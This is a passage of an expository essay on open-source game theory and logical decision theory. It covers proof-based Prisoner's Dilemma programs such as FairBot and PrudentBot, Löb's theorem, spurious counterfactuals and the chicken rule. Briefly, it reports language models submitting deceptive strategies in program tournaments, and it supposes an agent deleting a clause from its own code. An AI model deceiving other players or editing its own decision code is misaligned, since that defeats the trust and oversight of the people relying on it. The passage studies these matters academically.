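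One possible solution is for constrained maximisers to cooperate with people who *share their disposition*, whatever they expect those people to do. They would then only need to recognise the disposition. But this makes the definition circular, because the disposition is to cooperate with people who have that same disposition. This version also no longer calls for cooperating with unconditional cooperators, who cooperate but do not share the disposition.

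Writing the players as programs requires choosing between such versions. In *Artificial Morality*, Danielson built "moral robots" in the programming language Prolog and entered them in tournaments of games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, a game in which mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players. His conditional cooperators cooperate with anyone who cooperates with them. His reciprocal cooperators also require that the other player's cooperation depend on their own, so they exploit unconditional cooperators. A reciprocal cooperator gets 70 against an unconditional cooperator, while a conditional cooperator gets only 50, so reciprocal cooperators can displace conditional ones. Danielson's chapter on reciprocal cooperation is followed by one entitled "A Moral Monster?". *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law* (Philipps 1994) discusses both kinds of player in a study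 of how moral rules interact in computer simulations.

### A reader asks for the code

The problem of programming the rule came up again in 2012, in the comments on a sequel to orthonormal's primer, *Decision Theories*. The sequel describes a tournament of programs that can read each other's source code and keep no memory between rounds. One reader wanted to enter a program that would cooperate only with programs following the same rule, but the instruction "cooperate if and only if they will cooperate if and only if I will cooperate…" never ends. Checking for identical code would exclude programs that worked the same way but were written differently, and the reader wanted to cooperate with those too.

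Another commenter replied that the slogan "cooperate iff they play cooperate iff I play cooperate" was imprecise and suggested two readings. In the first, the program cooperates exactly when its move matches the opponent's. The table shows what this requires.

| Opponent | What the rule requires | Moves that satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| An exact copy | The moves always match, so cooperate | Cooperate |
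| Always cooperates | Cooperate exactly if you cooperate | Either |
| Always defects | Cooperate exactly if you defect | Neither |

The commenter preferred the second reading, on which the program cooperates if both "if I cooperate, they cooperate" and "if I defect, they defect" are true. The commenter expected this program to cooperate with its copy and to defect against any opponent whose move is fixed. However, these were meant as *material* conditionals, which are false only when the first part is true and the second part is false. Both are true exactly when the two moves match, so the second reading is equivalent to the first. It becomes a different rule only if the program has to *prove* the conditionals before it cooperates.

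The reader doubted that a program could prove anything about an opponent without running it, and worried that programs running each other would produce more and more copies. The commenter pointed out that people can prove how long a sorting method takes without trying it on every list. Similarly, a program can check whether any string of symbols up to some length is a valid proof of the statement it needs. Each step of this search is well defined, though the search would be far too slow to be practical.

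### Cooperating with an identical program

In the earliest exact version of the rule, a program cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. The economist Preston McAfee described such a program in 1984, as did the mathematician J. V. Howard in 1988. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls it CliqueBot. The program needs its own code for the comparison, but it can't simply contain a complete copy of itself. Instead, it can store a template with a gap in it and an instruction to fill the gap with the template. Following that instruction reproduces the whole program.

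In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz used this program to define a *program equilibrium*, a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by submitting a different one. If both players submit CliqueBot, they get 50 each. If Tanya submits any other program instead, Cinque's CliqueBot defects, and she gets at most 30. The two CliqueBots are therefore a program equilibrium in which both players cooperate, although mutual cooperation isn't a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

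This resolves the circularity in "people who share this disposition", because the code specifies exactly what they must share, but the requirement is far too strict. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that the two programs defect against each other if one copy has an added comment, even though the comment doesn't change how it runs. They also defect if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. If a population consisted of ten equally common versions of CliqueBot, paired at random, each would average only 32.

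A programmer could give CliqueBot a list of other programs to cooperate with. Barasz and colleagues consider this inelegant, because the programmer then does all the reasoning about which programs to trust. They want a program that can work out for itself whether an unfamiliar opponent will cooperate.

### Löb's theorem and FairBot

The program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. The proofs use Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can assign a number to every program, statement and proof, so PA can express claims such as "program X cooperates with program Y". PA ⊢ φ means that PA proves φ, and □φ is the statement, within PA, that a proof of φ exists.

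FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as PA proves only true statements. But what two FairBots do against each other looks undetermined, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 settles the matter:

If PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ.

By Löb's theorem, if PA can prove □φ → φ, meaning that φ is true if PA can prove it, then PA can prove φ. So PA can prove □φ → φ only for statements that it can prove anyway. This is surprising because we trust PA, and so might expect it to prove □φ → φ for every statement. If φ is a contradiction, □φ → φ amounts to the claim that PA is consistent. PA therefore can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, which, as *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes, is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

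To derive FairBot's behaviour, suppose two programmers have written it separately, as FairBot₁ and FairBot₂. Let A be "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂" and B be "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁". PA proves each of the following lines.

1. (□A → B) and (□B → A). This follows from the programs' definitions, since each cooperates if there is a proof that the other does.
2. (□A and □B) → (A and B). This combines the two halves of line 1.
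3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B). A proof that both cooperate contains a proof about each.
4. □(A and B) → (A and B). This follows from lines 3 and 2.
5. A and B. This follows from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

Both programs therefore find their proofs and cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev. The derivation doesn't depend on the programs' exact code, so FairBots written in different programming languages also cooperate. They still cooperate if they search for proofs in different formal systems, provided the systems share enough arithmetic.

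The derivation answers Smith's objection for these programs. Mutual defection would be consistent with the plain rule but not with FairBot's definition, because the proof of cooperation exists and both programs act on it without either having to wait for the other to move first.

FairBot defects if it finds no proof that its opponent cooperates, and this default decides the outcome. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, studied a program with the opposite default, CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"). It looks for a proof that its opponent defects, and cooperates if it finds none. By the same argument, two copies of CUPOD that search long enough each find a proof that the other defects, so both defect and get 30 each. Both FairBot and CUPOD can be described informally as cooperating with those who cooperate and defecting against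 those who defect.

Critch and his co-authors left open what happens when CUPOD meets DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), which is FairBot with a limit on the length of its proofs. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, solved this for a particular proof system in which the two moves play symmetrical roles. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other and every proof into another proof of the same length, so the two programs must make opposite moves. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so DUPOC defects and gets 70, while CUPOD cooperates and gets 10. One player can therefore exploit another even when both follow recognisable versions of "cooperate only with those who cooperate".

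### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates (CooperateBot), although it could safely take the 70. Barasz and colleagues consider this a mistake. They give the deliberately silly example of a person with a cold deciding whether to go out and infect her friends. The virus could "defect" by mutating into something that would put her in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. She doesn't owe it help spreading in return, and should stay at home.

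Their alternative, PrudentBot, cooperates with an opponent X if both of these conditions hold:

- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot, the program that always defects.

PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent. PrudentBot needs the stronger system to verify that programs like FairBot defect against DefectBot. FairBot does so because PA doesn't prove that DefectBot cooperates. PA proves that DefectBot defects, but it can't rule out that it also proves the opposite, because that would require proving its own consistency. PA+1 can rule this out, so FairBot meets PrudentBot's second condition. The two programs then each cooperate if PA proves that the other does, and Löb's theorem applies as before. The same reasoning makes two PrudentBots cooperate.

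The table gives the payoff of the program on the left against each opponent.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 50 | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| **DefectBot** | 70 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| **FairBot** | 50 | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| **PrudentBot** | 70 | 30 | 50 | 50 |

PrudentBot does at least as well against each of these four opponents as any other program in the table. It treats unconditional cooperators the same way Danielson's reciprocal cooperators do, but identifies them by how they play against a third program.

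The third program is necessary. Barasz and colleagues consider programs that decide only by what is provable about how they and their opponents behave. They show that if such a program provably cooperates with FairBot and ignores how its opponent treats third parties, it also cooperates with CooperateBot. This result applies to the version of the 2012 thread's rule that requires proofs of the two conditionals. Against an opponent that always cooperates, "our moves match" means "I cooperate", so the program cooperates if PA proves that it cooperates. By Löb's theorem, PA does prove this, so the program cooperates, although the commenter had expected it to defect.

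No program, including PrudentBot, can be the best against every possible opponent, because someone can always write an opponent that defects against that program and cooperates with all others. Barasz and colleagues give the example of a perverse opponent called TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. CooperateBot gets 50 against it and PrudentBot gets 30. A reader of the 2012 sequel used this kind of case to argue that no decision theory could be correct for the tournament. Orthonormal replied that a player trying to maximise its stated payoffs wouldn't punish others for their decision theory. With the table's payoffs, if every opponent were either a PrudentBot or a TrollBot, CooperateBot would be a better choice than PrudentBot only if more than two-thirds of them were TrollBots.

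### Limits on the length of proofs

Barasz and colleagues define FairBot and PrudentBot so that their actions depend on whether a proof of any length exists, which no program can check in general. A program that can run has to limit its search. Barasz and colleagues stated that their results carry over to limited searches with suitable settings, and Critch proved this for FairBot.

Critch's FairBot_k considers only proofs of up to k characters. If k is too small for any relevant proof, two copies playing each other defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what happens when k is enormous. He reports that all of them either predicted defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation, and that he was wrong at first too. Most expected each copy's proof search to keep leading back to the other's until both reached the limit.

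His bounded version of Löb's theorem shows otherwise. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let □ₙ mean "there is a proof of at most n characters". If the proof system proves

□_f(k) p(k) → p(k) for every k,

then there is some number beyond which it proves p(k) for every k. The allowance f(k) only has to grow somewhat faster than the number of digits in k, given an efficient way of encoding proofs. For FairBot, p(k) is "FairBot_k cooperates with its copy" and f(k) is k. The copies cooperate because one general argument covers all large values of k at once. To apply it to a particular k, a proof mainly has to write that number down, and a million takes only 20 binary digits. The proof therefore fits within the limit, however long the imagined regress would be.

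Critch extended the result to pairs of different programs. Roughly, each program must cooperate whenever there is a short enough proof that the other cooperates, and the permitted proof length must increase with the length of the opponent's code.

PrudentBot is harder to limit in this way, because it relies on facts about failed searches. Proving that no proof exists within k symbols may itself take more than k symbols. Duclaux and colleagues give the example of CupodTrollBot, which searches for a proof that its opponent is CUPOD and cooperates if it finds none. It therefore cooperates with DUPOC, but DUPOC cooperates in return only if it can prove, within its own limit, that CupodTrollBot's search fails. Whether it can, and so whether it gets 50 or 70, depends on an unsolved problem about how long certain consistency proofs must be. The specification is complete, so anyone who could finish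 running the programs would get the same result, but nobody currently knows what that result is.

Duclaux and colleagues wrote their theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. AI systems wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code. The work refuted one of Critch, Dennis and Russell's examples, so even specialists with exact definitions had misjudged how such programs behave.

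They also simulated populations drawn from eight programs, including DUPOC, CUPOD, CooperateBot and DefectBot. In each population, programs with above-average payoffs became more common. Every population ended in full cooperation on the assumption that programs can't find the disputed proofs within their limits, and 95.9% did on the opposite assumption. Mutual defection remained an equilibrium in both cases.

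### Simulation and language models

Simulating the opponent is a more obvious way to predict it than searching for proofs, but two programs that simulate each other never finish. In 2019 the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld solved this problem with a version of FairBot that cooperates with a small probability ε without looking at the opponent. Otherwise it simulates the opponent's move against it and copies that move. When two copies of this program meet, each simulation has a chance ε of ending the chain, so the chain ends with probability 1. The last program in the chain cooperates and each earlier one copies that move, so both players cooperate. If ε is 0.05, the chain has an average of 19 simulations.

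Unlike FairBot, this program can lose to a defector. With ε at 0.05, it averages 29 against DefectBot, which averages 32. But a program that cooperated would have got 50 in DefectBot's place, so submitting DefectBot is still a mistake.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) explains why the method doesn't work well with more than two players. In a three-player game, each program would simulate each of the other two with probability 1 − ε. Every simulation would start an average of 2 − 2ε new ones, which is 1.9 if ε is 0.05, so the number of simulations would grow exponentially.

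*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) examines whether different kinds of fair program cooperate with each other. Löb's theorem suggests that Oesterheld's program and FairBot do. If FairBot cooperates, Oesterheld's program certainly cooperates, whether or not it copies FairBot's move. A proof that Oesterheld's program cooperates would make FairBot cooperate, which would in turn make Oesterheld's program cooperate. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists.

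More recent work uses language models to write or read the programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had models submit programs in repeated games and revise them between rounds. Some of the resulting strategies were cooperative, some simply maximised payoffs, and some were deceptive. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models as approximate interpreters of other players' programs. This avoids the impractical search for proofs but loses FairBot's guarantee against exploitation, which depends on FairBot never accepting a false claim about its opponent.

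### Whether open source code changes the game

One reader of the 2012 sequel objected that programs with access to each other's code are playing a "Prisoners' Meta-Dilemma" rather than the Prisoner's Dilemma. The reader argued that in a properly defined game, a player's way of deciding lies outside the game, and others can observe it only indirectly. On this view, the real players are the programmers, and each should estimate how likely each opposing program is and submit the program with the highest expected payoff against them.

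Orthonormal agreed that this is a different game, like the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but considered it worth studying because some real conflicts resemble it, such as a cold war in which each side has spies in the other's government.

The usual arguments for defecting don't single out DefectBot when players choose programs. Howard's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* lists three: mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, defecting has the best worst case, and defecting dominates. But two CliqueBots are also in equilibrium, FairBot also guarantees at least 30, and DefectBot doesn't dominate FairBot, because DefectBot gets 30 against a FairBot, whereas a second FairBot would get 50.

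The opposing program reads the programmer's submission, so her choice causally affects its move. If she expects to face another FairBot, CDT recommends submitting FairBot over DefectBot, so she doesn't need EDT to justify that choice.

Critch sees a problem for CDT once the programs are running. Suppose two FairBots run in separate rooms and print their moves simultaneously. Neither move affects the other, so by causal reasoning each FairBot would do better to print "defect". Critch calls this reasoning misplaced, because FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects, so one FairBot can't defect while the other cooperates. A causal theorist can answer that the programmer has already made the decision and the program is only carrying it out. This is the earlier disagreement about whether a theory assesses acts or dispositions, and access to source code doesn't resolve it.

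Duclaux and colleagues connect the two games by varying how much each program learns about the other. They prove that source code makes no difference if each player can always swap their program for one that makes a different move but looks the same to the opponent. If nobody randomises over programs, the possible outcomes are then exactly the Nash equilibria of the original game, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma both players defect. This supports the objection within standard game theory, but it doesn't settle the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, because the theorem holds the other player's move fixed, as CDT does.

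Programs can cooperate without complete access, however. In their experiments, each program received only a probability distribution over the programs it might be facing, and cooperated if enough of that probability fell on programs it would cooperate with if it knew their identity. Transparency was the share of uncertainty about the opponent that the distribution removed. When programs required a probability of 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 full cooperation became possible and every simulated population reached it. When they required only 0.5, a transparency of 0.14 was enough. These thresholds depend on the eight programs and the measure of similarity used. With a different measure, the second threshold was 0.07.

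Barasz and colleagues answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether their result shows that sufficiently rational players will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. They note that the result assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of code and may require enormous computations, and they see only the slightest analogy with people's ability to read each other.

The objection is a good answer to anyone who cites FairBot as proof that rational strangers would cooperate. It is a much weaker criticism of FairBot as an exact version of the plain rule, because a player can't follow that rule, in English or in code, without some way of knowing what the other player will do. Gauthier had to make his people translucent for the same reason.

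## A program that reasons about its own choice

FairBot and PrudentBot search for proofs about their opponents, and their programmers decided beforehand which move to make after finding each proof. A more general program would work out what follows from each of its options and choose the best one. Many people would describe sensible choice this way, and defenders of EDT and CDT could both accept the description.

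The 2012 sequel to orthonormal's *Decision Theories* turns it into a program, X, for the tournament in which programs can read each other's code. Orthonormal calls the method *naive decision theory*:

1. For each option, assume that X outputs it and try to prove a statement of the form "if X outputs this option, the payoff is u".
2. If this succeeds for every option, output the one with the highest u.
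3. Otherwise, play a Nash equilibrium strategy.

X can choose badly even in a game with no opponent, although its proof search never returns a false statement. The search may answer "Unknown", and some of these failures are unavoidable because no program can deduce the output of every other program. If these failures were the only problem, the worst outcome would seem to be a cautious Nash equilibrium.

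### One dollar or ten

Suppose X gets 1 dollar for outputting a and 10 dollars for outputting b. Orthonormal wants X to reason as follows:

1. If X outputs a, the payoff is 1.
2. If X outputs b, the payoff is 10.
3. X outputs b.

But X could also reason like this:

1. X outputs a.
2. If X outputs a, the payoff is 1.
3. If X outputs b, the payoff is 0.
4. X outputs a, because 1 is more than 0.

X's proofs use *material* conditionals, like those in the 2012 thread's cooperation rule, so the third line is false only if its "if" part is true and its "then" part is false. The line can therefore be true, even though it looks false because b yields 10.

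| X outputs b | The payoff is 0 | "If X outputs b, the payoff is 0" |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | True |
| Yes | No | False |
| No | Yes | True |
| No | No | True |

Similarly, someone who promises "if it rains, I'll drive you" has not broken their word on a dry day, whether or not they drive. Since X outputs a and gets 1 dollar, the last row of the table applies and the third line is true. "If X outputs b, the payoff is 10" and "If X outputs b, the payoff is a million" are also true. These statements don't contradict each other, because together they only imply that X doesn't output b.

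X needs to know what the payoff *would* be if it output b, which is 10. Instead, it treats the third line as describing the result of choosing b, although that conditional is true only because its first part is false. Orthonormal therefore calls the third line a *spurious counterfactual*. The reasoning is circular but consistent, since X outputs a because of the third line, which is true because X outputs a. X can't prove a spurious counterfactual about the option it does output, because a conditional that gave the wrong payoff for that option would be false.

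It may seem that X could never get started, because it would have to prove that it outputs a before it has chosen. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, shows how Löb's theorem makes this possible, using payoffs of 5 and 10. Suppose that X tests possible payoffs for each option in a fixed order and accepts the first one for which PA proves the conditional. For a it tests 1 first, and for b it tests 0 first. PA can then prove each of these steps:

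1. If there is a proof that X outputs a, there is also a proof that X doesn't output b.
2. In that case there is a proof of "if X outputs b, the payoff is 0", since its first part is provably false.
3. X accepts 0 as the payoff for b, because it tests 0 before 10. It accepts 1 as the payoff for a, so it outputs a.
4. Therefore, if there is a proof that X outputs a, X outputs a.
5. By Löb's theorem, X outputs a.

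The argument depends on PA's ability to prove facts about the order in which X looks for proofs. Without these facts, one could not infer from the existence of a proof that X finds it first.

The same thing can happen in Newcomb's problem. If X can prove that it takes both boxes, it can also prove "if X takes one box, the payoff is 0", and so it takes both. If it finds only the genuine conditionals, that taking one box pays $1,000,000 and taking both pays $1,000, it takes one. A program that works out what follows from each option and picks the best can therefore make either choice, even when the predictor is perfect and the program can read the code of the whole game.

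### Why simple patches fail

Orthonormal points out that forbidding X from using "X outputs a" as a step in a proof doesn't help, because statements about numbers can encode statements about programs. X might prove a statement that appears to be only about numbers but encodes "X outputs a", and no program can recognise every such encoding of itself.

Another patch has X prove only what its *opponent* will do given each of X's options, and then look up the payoffs in a table. Orthonormal could not see how an opponent would exploit this version in an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. But X must accept the table as given, because it can't safely work out the payoffs from the game's code. X might also prove something spurious about the opponent, and so defect against its own copy or take both of Newcomb's boxes.

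Two constructions from the same forum were meant to show that we can't always rely on X to find the genuine conditionals first, even though their proofs seem simpler. In the example, the proof that b yields 10 needs only the rules of the game.

The first comes from cousin_it (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. (cousin_it is the forum name of Vladimir Slepnev. UDT is updateless decision theory, which selects a policy by asking what follows if the agent's algorithm adopts it.) A program A gets 5 for outputting 1 and 10 for outputting anything else. An adviser, Q, gives A a proof, and A follows its recommendation if the proof is valid. Let M be this statement:

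If A outputs 1, it gets 5, and if A outputs anything else, it gets at most 5.

Q searches through all possible proofs and passes only a proof of M to A. If M is provable, Q will find the proof, and A will output 1. Both halves of M are then true, the second because A doesn't output anything else. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves that if M is provable, then M is true. By Löb's theorem, M is provable, so A outputs 1 and gets 5 instead of 10.

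Q never gives A an invalid proof. Vladimir Nesov, another forum member, attributed the danger to Q rejecting the natural proofs and A acting on what Q finds. An ordinary search accepts any proof that settles the question, so it doesn't reject the natural ones.

A search can still go wrong by accident. cousin_it imagines adding a long calculation to the part of the game that pays 10. The genuine proof has to include that calculation, but the spurious one can leave it out and may now be much shorter than the genuine one. A program that looks first at options with short proofs could then choose 1. If the long calculation led to a payoff of 0 instead of 10, the same program might choose correctly for a spurious reason, and testing its choices would not reveal the fault.

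The second construction, by a commenter called gRR, rigs the game instead of the agent's proof search. The agent goes through PA's proofs in order of length and acts on the first that shows some option to be best. The game searches, up to a very large limit, for a proof in the stronger system PA+1 that the agent outputs 1. If it finds one, it pays 5 for option 1 and nothing for the others. If it finds none, it pays 10 for option 2 and nothing for the others. gRR gave an eleven-line argument that the agent outputs 1, and orthonormal's sequel cites this as a proof that a malicious game can fool a sound program.

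cousin_it had already found gaps in several of gRR's earlier attempts, and questioned the second line of this one. gRR did not reply, but the doubt was justified. The line is supposed to rule out any true statement that makes another option look best. Suppose, however, that the agent outputs 1 and gets 5. Then the statement "if it outputs 2, it gets 5, and if it doesn't, it gets at most 5" is true, because the first half has a false condition and the second half is correct. gRR's conclusion may still be right, but the posted argument doesn't establish it. It fails because of the same property of material conditionals that the trap was meant to exploit.

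### Underspecified or faulty

One of orthonormal's readers found the one-dollar example unconvincing. If X is assuming that it outputs b, the reader argued, a proof that it outputs a would be a contradiction, which a good prover should avoid. After another commenter's explanation, the reader restated the problem more clearly than the original post had. Whichever option X outputs, every other option involves a false assumption, from which X can derive any payoff, including a terrible one, so the option it outputs will look best. Since this argument works for any option, the reader concluded that the description was too incomplete to determine what the program would do, though not necessarily faulty.

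Benson-Tilsen fills in the missing part of the description for one class of programs. Each program has a list of possible payoffs for every option, in the order it tests them. It can consult a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that determines whether PA proves a given statement. For each option, the program accepts the first payoff for which PA proves the conditional. It then picks the option with the highest accepted payoff.

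For each option, the program accepts either the true payoff or the first one on that option's list. If PA proves a false payoff for an option, it also proves the true one from the game's rules. Together, these imply that the program doesn't take the option. Every conditional about that option is then provable, so the program accepts whichever payoff it tests first. Benson-Tilsen proves that one can calculate the program's choice from the true payoffs, the first payoff on each list, and the tie-breaking rule.

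If there are two options and ties go to b, the program outputs a exactly when the first payoff it tests for b is lower than both the first payoff it tests for a and the 1 dollar that a actually pays. The table applies this rule to the game with 1 and 10 dollars, when the possible payoffs are 0, 1 and 10.

| First payoff tested for a | First payoff tested for b | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | a |
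| 10 | 0 | a |
| 0 | 0 | b |
| 0 | 1 | b |
| 10 | 10 | b |

If ties went to a, the output in the third row would change to a. So the reader was right that the English description doesn't determine the answer. The search order and the tie-breaking rule are both part of the specification, even though most programmers would write the tie-breaking rule without thinking about it.

Even a completely specified program can choose badly. The programs in the first two rows take 1 dollar when they could have had 10. Writing out the procedure lets the programmer discover this, but the programmer still has to find an order that works. Benson-Tilsen shows that only one kind of order guarantees the best payoff whatever the true payoffs are: for every option, the program must first test a payoff at least as high as any that is possible.

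This order works because a proof that the program won't take an option no longer leads the program to avoid it. If PA proved that the program doesn't output b, the program would accept the highest possible payoff for b. It would then output either b or another option that PA had proved it doesn't output, so PA would have proved something false. As long as PA proves only true statements, this never happens, and the program finds only genuine payoffs.

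### Acting against one's own predictions

Nesov had already proposed a more direct way to get the same effect. Before looking at payoffs, the program checks each option for a proof that it won't take it. If it finds such a proof, it takes that option at once. This step is known as the *chicken rule*, or "playing chicken with the universe", because the program is written to act against any proof that it won't take an option.

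*A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, which cousin_it posted in 2011, applies the rule to Newcomb's problem. The whole problem is a program that runs the agent twice. The first run decides whether the predictor fills the opaque box, and the second decides which boxes the agent takes. The argument that the agent takes one box has three steps:

1. PA proves that one-boxing pays 1,000,000 and two-boxing pays 1,000. One can read this off the program without analysing how the agent decides, since both runs give the same answer.
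2. Suppose PA also proved another payoff for one-boxing, say 42. Together with the first step, this would prove that the agent doesn't take one box. By the chicken rule, the agent would then take one box, and PA would have proved something false. The same holds for two-boxing.
3. The agent therefore finds only the payoffs in the first step, and takes one box.

The same reasoning leads to cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma between identical programs. The method is exact and gives the same answers as EDT on both problems, without using credences about how alike the players are.

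The guarantee requires the halting oracle. A program without one could limit the length of its proofs, as Critch's FairBot does. But proofs of a spurious payoff and of the genuine one refute the option only when combined, and the combined proof is longer than either, so the program would need to search for refutations well beyond the length at which it accepts a payoff. cousin_it was dissatisfied with an earlier version of the theory for a related reason, which was that its limit was a "magic constant" that nobody could derive from the description of the world.

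The rule also looks perverse. One of orthonormal's readers imagined a president who presses the nuclear button because he has proved that he won't. A program with sound axioms never finds such a proof, so it never carries out the threat. The reader worried that the axioms might be inconsistent, in which case the program could carry it out.

Benson-Tilsen adds that the program seems to be sabotaging its knowledge of itself, and that it might delete the clause if it could edit its own code. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski studies the more general question of which properties of an agent persist when it can change itself, and sketches results for several versions of updateless decision theory.

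Even with an oracle, the rule doesn't always lead to a choice. Suppose two programs follow it in the Prisoner's Dilemma and differ only in that the first checks defection first and the second checks cooperation first. PA can't prove its own consistency. If PA were inconsistent, every statement would be provable, and each program would take the option it checks first. The first would defect and get 70, and the second would cooperate and get 10, so these are the only payoffs that PA could prove for those choices. Defecting always yields at least 30, so the second program won't cooperate for 10. PA then can't prove that the first program would get 70 by defecting, and that program halts without a decision. Two copies that check in the same order would have cooperated.

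*Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* points out that the method also assumes the program can tell which of two utilities is larger. The program usually can if the utilities are whole numbers or fractions, but even the oracle may not be enough for arbitrary real numbers. The post proposes a different algorithm that needs no oracle.

### Substitution and random choice

Some of orthonormal's readers thought that no practical programmer would let a program reason about its own code. In their version, X treats its output as an unknown quantity. It replaces every mention of "the output of X" with b, calculates the payoff, and then does the same with a. If the calculation produces the value b, X is not allowed to replace it with "the output of X". X also never examines how it decides, so it cannot prove that it outputs a.

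In the one-player game, this gives 1 for a and 10 for b. In Newcomb's problem, the answer depends on where X makes the replacement. If X substitutes the choice in both runs of the agent, it calculates 1,000,000 dollars for "one box" and 1,000 for "both boxes". If it substitutes only in the second run and treats the predictor's run as fixed, two-boxing is better by 1,000 dollars. The first calculation gives the same answer as EDT, and the second gives the same answer as CDT.

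Substitution thus avoids spurious proofs, but X has to find every copy of itself in the world. This is easy when the game's code refers to X by name, but much harder when a predictor runs a rewritten version of X or another player reaches the same decision by slightly different steps. The agent with the halting oracle doesn't need a list of its copies, because it can use any equivalence that PA can prove. One advocate of substitution conceded that a prover given enough time might also reconstruct X's code from first principles and run into the old contradictions, though he thought this would take longer than the lifetime of the stars.

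Another way to keep every option possible is to have the program choose at random on rare occasions, so that it can no longer prove that it won't output b. cousin_it objected, in the discussion of his malicious adviser, that this doesn't help with copies. If the chooser and the predictor's copy share one source of randomness, the programmer has in effect told the program where its copy is. If their sources are independent, the chooser's random choices are unrelated to the prediction, and the program reasons much as CDT does.

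*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* examines agents that assign probabilities to mathematical statements, learn from experience, and sometimes choose at random as an experiment. In a game that pays 5 or 10, such an agent learns to choose 10 except when it is experimenting. But an agent that makes many decisions will sometimes try a disastrous option to keep its probabilities defined. Experimenting with an option also may not show the agent what would happen if it chose that option deliberately.

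### What would have followed

These repairs block some bad conditionals but don't define what makes one good. In the post on halting oracles, cousin_it calls the bad ones "silly" and the good ones "serious", and admits that nobody can state the difference exactly. One reader proposed that a conditional is silly if the shortest way to prove it is to refute its first part or prove its second. cousin_it answered that one could change the formal system to make some proofs longer, which would change the test's results. Whether b would have paid 10 should not depend on how a logician writes the axioms. The reader also suggested counting a conditional as serious if one can prove it without knowing how the agent works, but doubted that every serious conditional would pass this test.

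A stronger difficulty comes from *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. A world pays 5 for option 2. For option 1, it pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent outputs 1 if PA proves "if the agent outputs 1, it gets 10", and otherwise outputs 2. Since mathematicians are confident that PA is consistent, it seems obvious that option 1 would pay 10. Yet PA can prove that it would pay nothing:

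1. Suppose the agent outputs 1. Then PA proves "if the agent outputs 1, it gets 10".
2. PA can check that this proof exists, so it also proves that the agent outputs 1.
3. PA therefore proves that the agent gets 10, and hence that PA is consistent.
4. By Gödel's theorem, a system like PA that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. The agent therefore gets 0.

The agent outputs 2 and gets 5. The chicken rule would not be triggered here, because PA doesn't prove that the agent won't output 1. Such a proof would show that some statement is unprovable, which PA can't do without proving its own consistency. The post argues that we should trust the intuition that the conditional is wrong, since the agent's output doesn't affect whether arithmetic is consistent. If that is right, a conditional can mislead an agent even when PA doesn't disprove its antecedent.

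A *counterpossible* is a statement about what would follow if something impossible were true. If X is a fixed program that outputs a, then "X outputs b" is as impossible as a false sum, so any claim about what would happen if X output b is a counterpossible. On the orthodox view of counterfactuals, all counterpossibles are true, which would make them useless for comparing options. Jenny (2018) argues against this view in *Counterpossibles in Science*, using examples from the theory of computation. No algorithm can decide which formulas of logic are valid. Mathematicians accept that if one could, an algorithm could also decide which programs halt, but they reject the claim that an algorithm could then decide every truth of arithmetic, so some counterpossibles appear to be false.

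Jenny's examples suggest that "b would have paid 10" can be true while "b would have paid 0" is false. But his theory concerns what would be computable if some unsolvable problem were solvable, whereas a decision theory needs an account of what would change if a particular program returned a different answer. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, by Soares and Fallenstein, tries to give such an account, first with causal diagrams and then with proof search. *Cheating Death in Damascus* acknowledges that functional decision theory depends on the same missing account.

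*On the Proof-Theoretic Structure of Counterfactual Inference* (Więckowski, 2025) develops proof rules for drawing conclusions from counterfactual assumptions without first describing other possible worlds. Each assumption has a mode that reflects its factual status, so a derivation can treat a supposition contrary to fact differently from an ordinary premise. Naive decision theory doesn't make this distinction, so once X has proved that it outputs a, anything follows from the false premise "X outputs b". To use rules of this kind, a programmer would still have to decide which facts about X's code to keep while supposing that X outputs b.

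## Functional decision theory and its missing step

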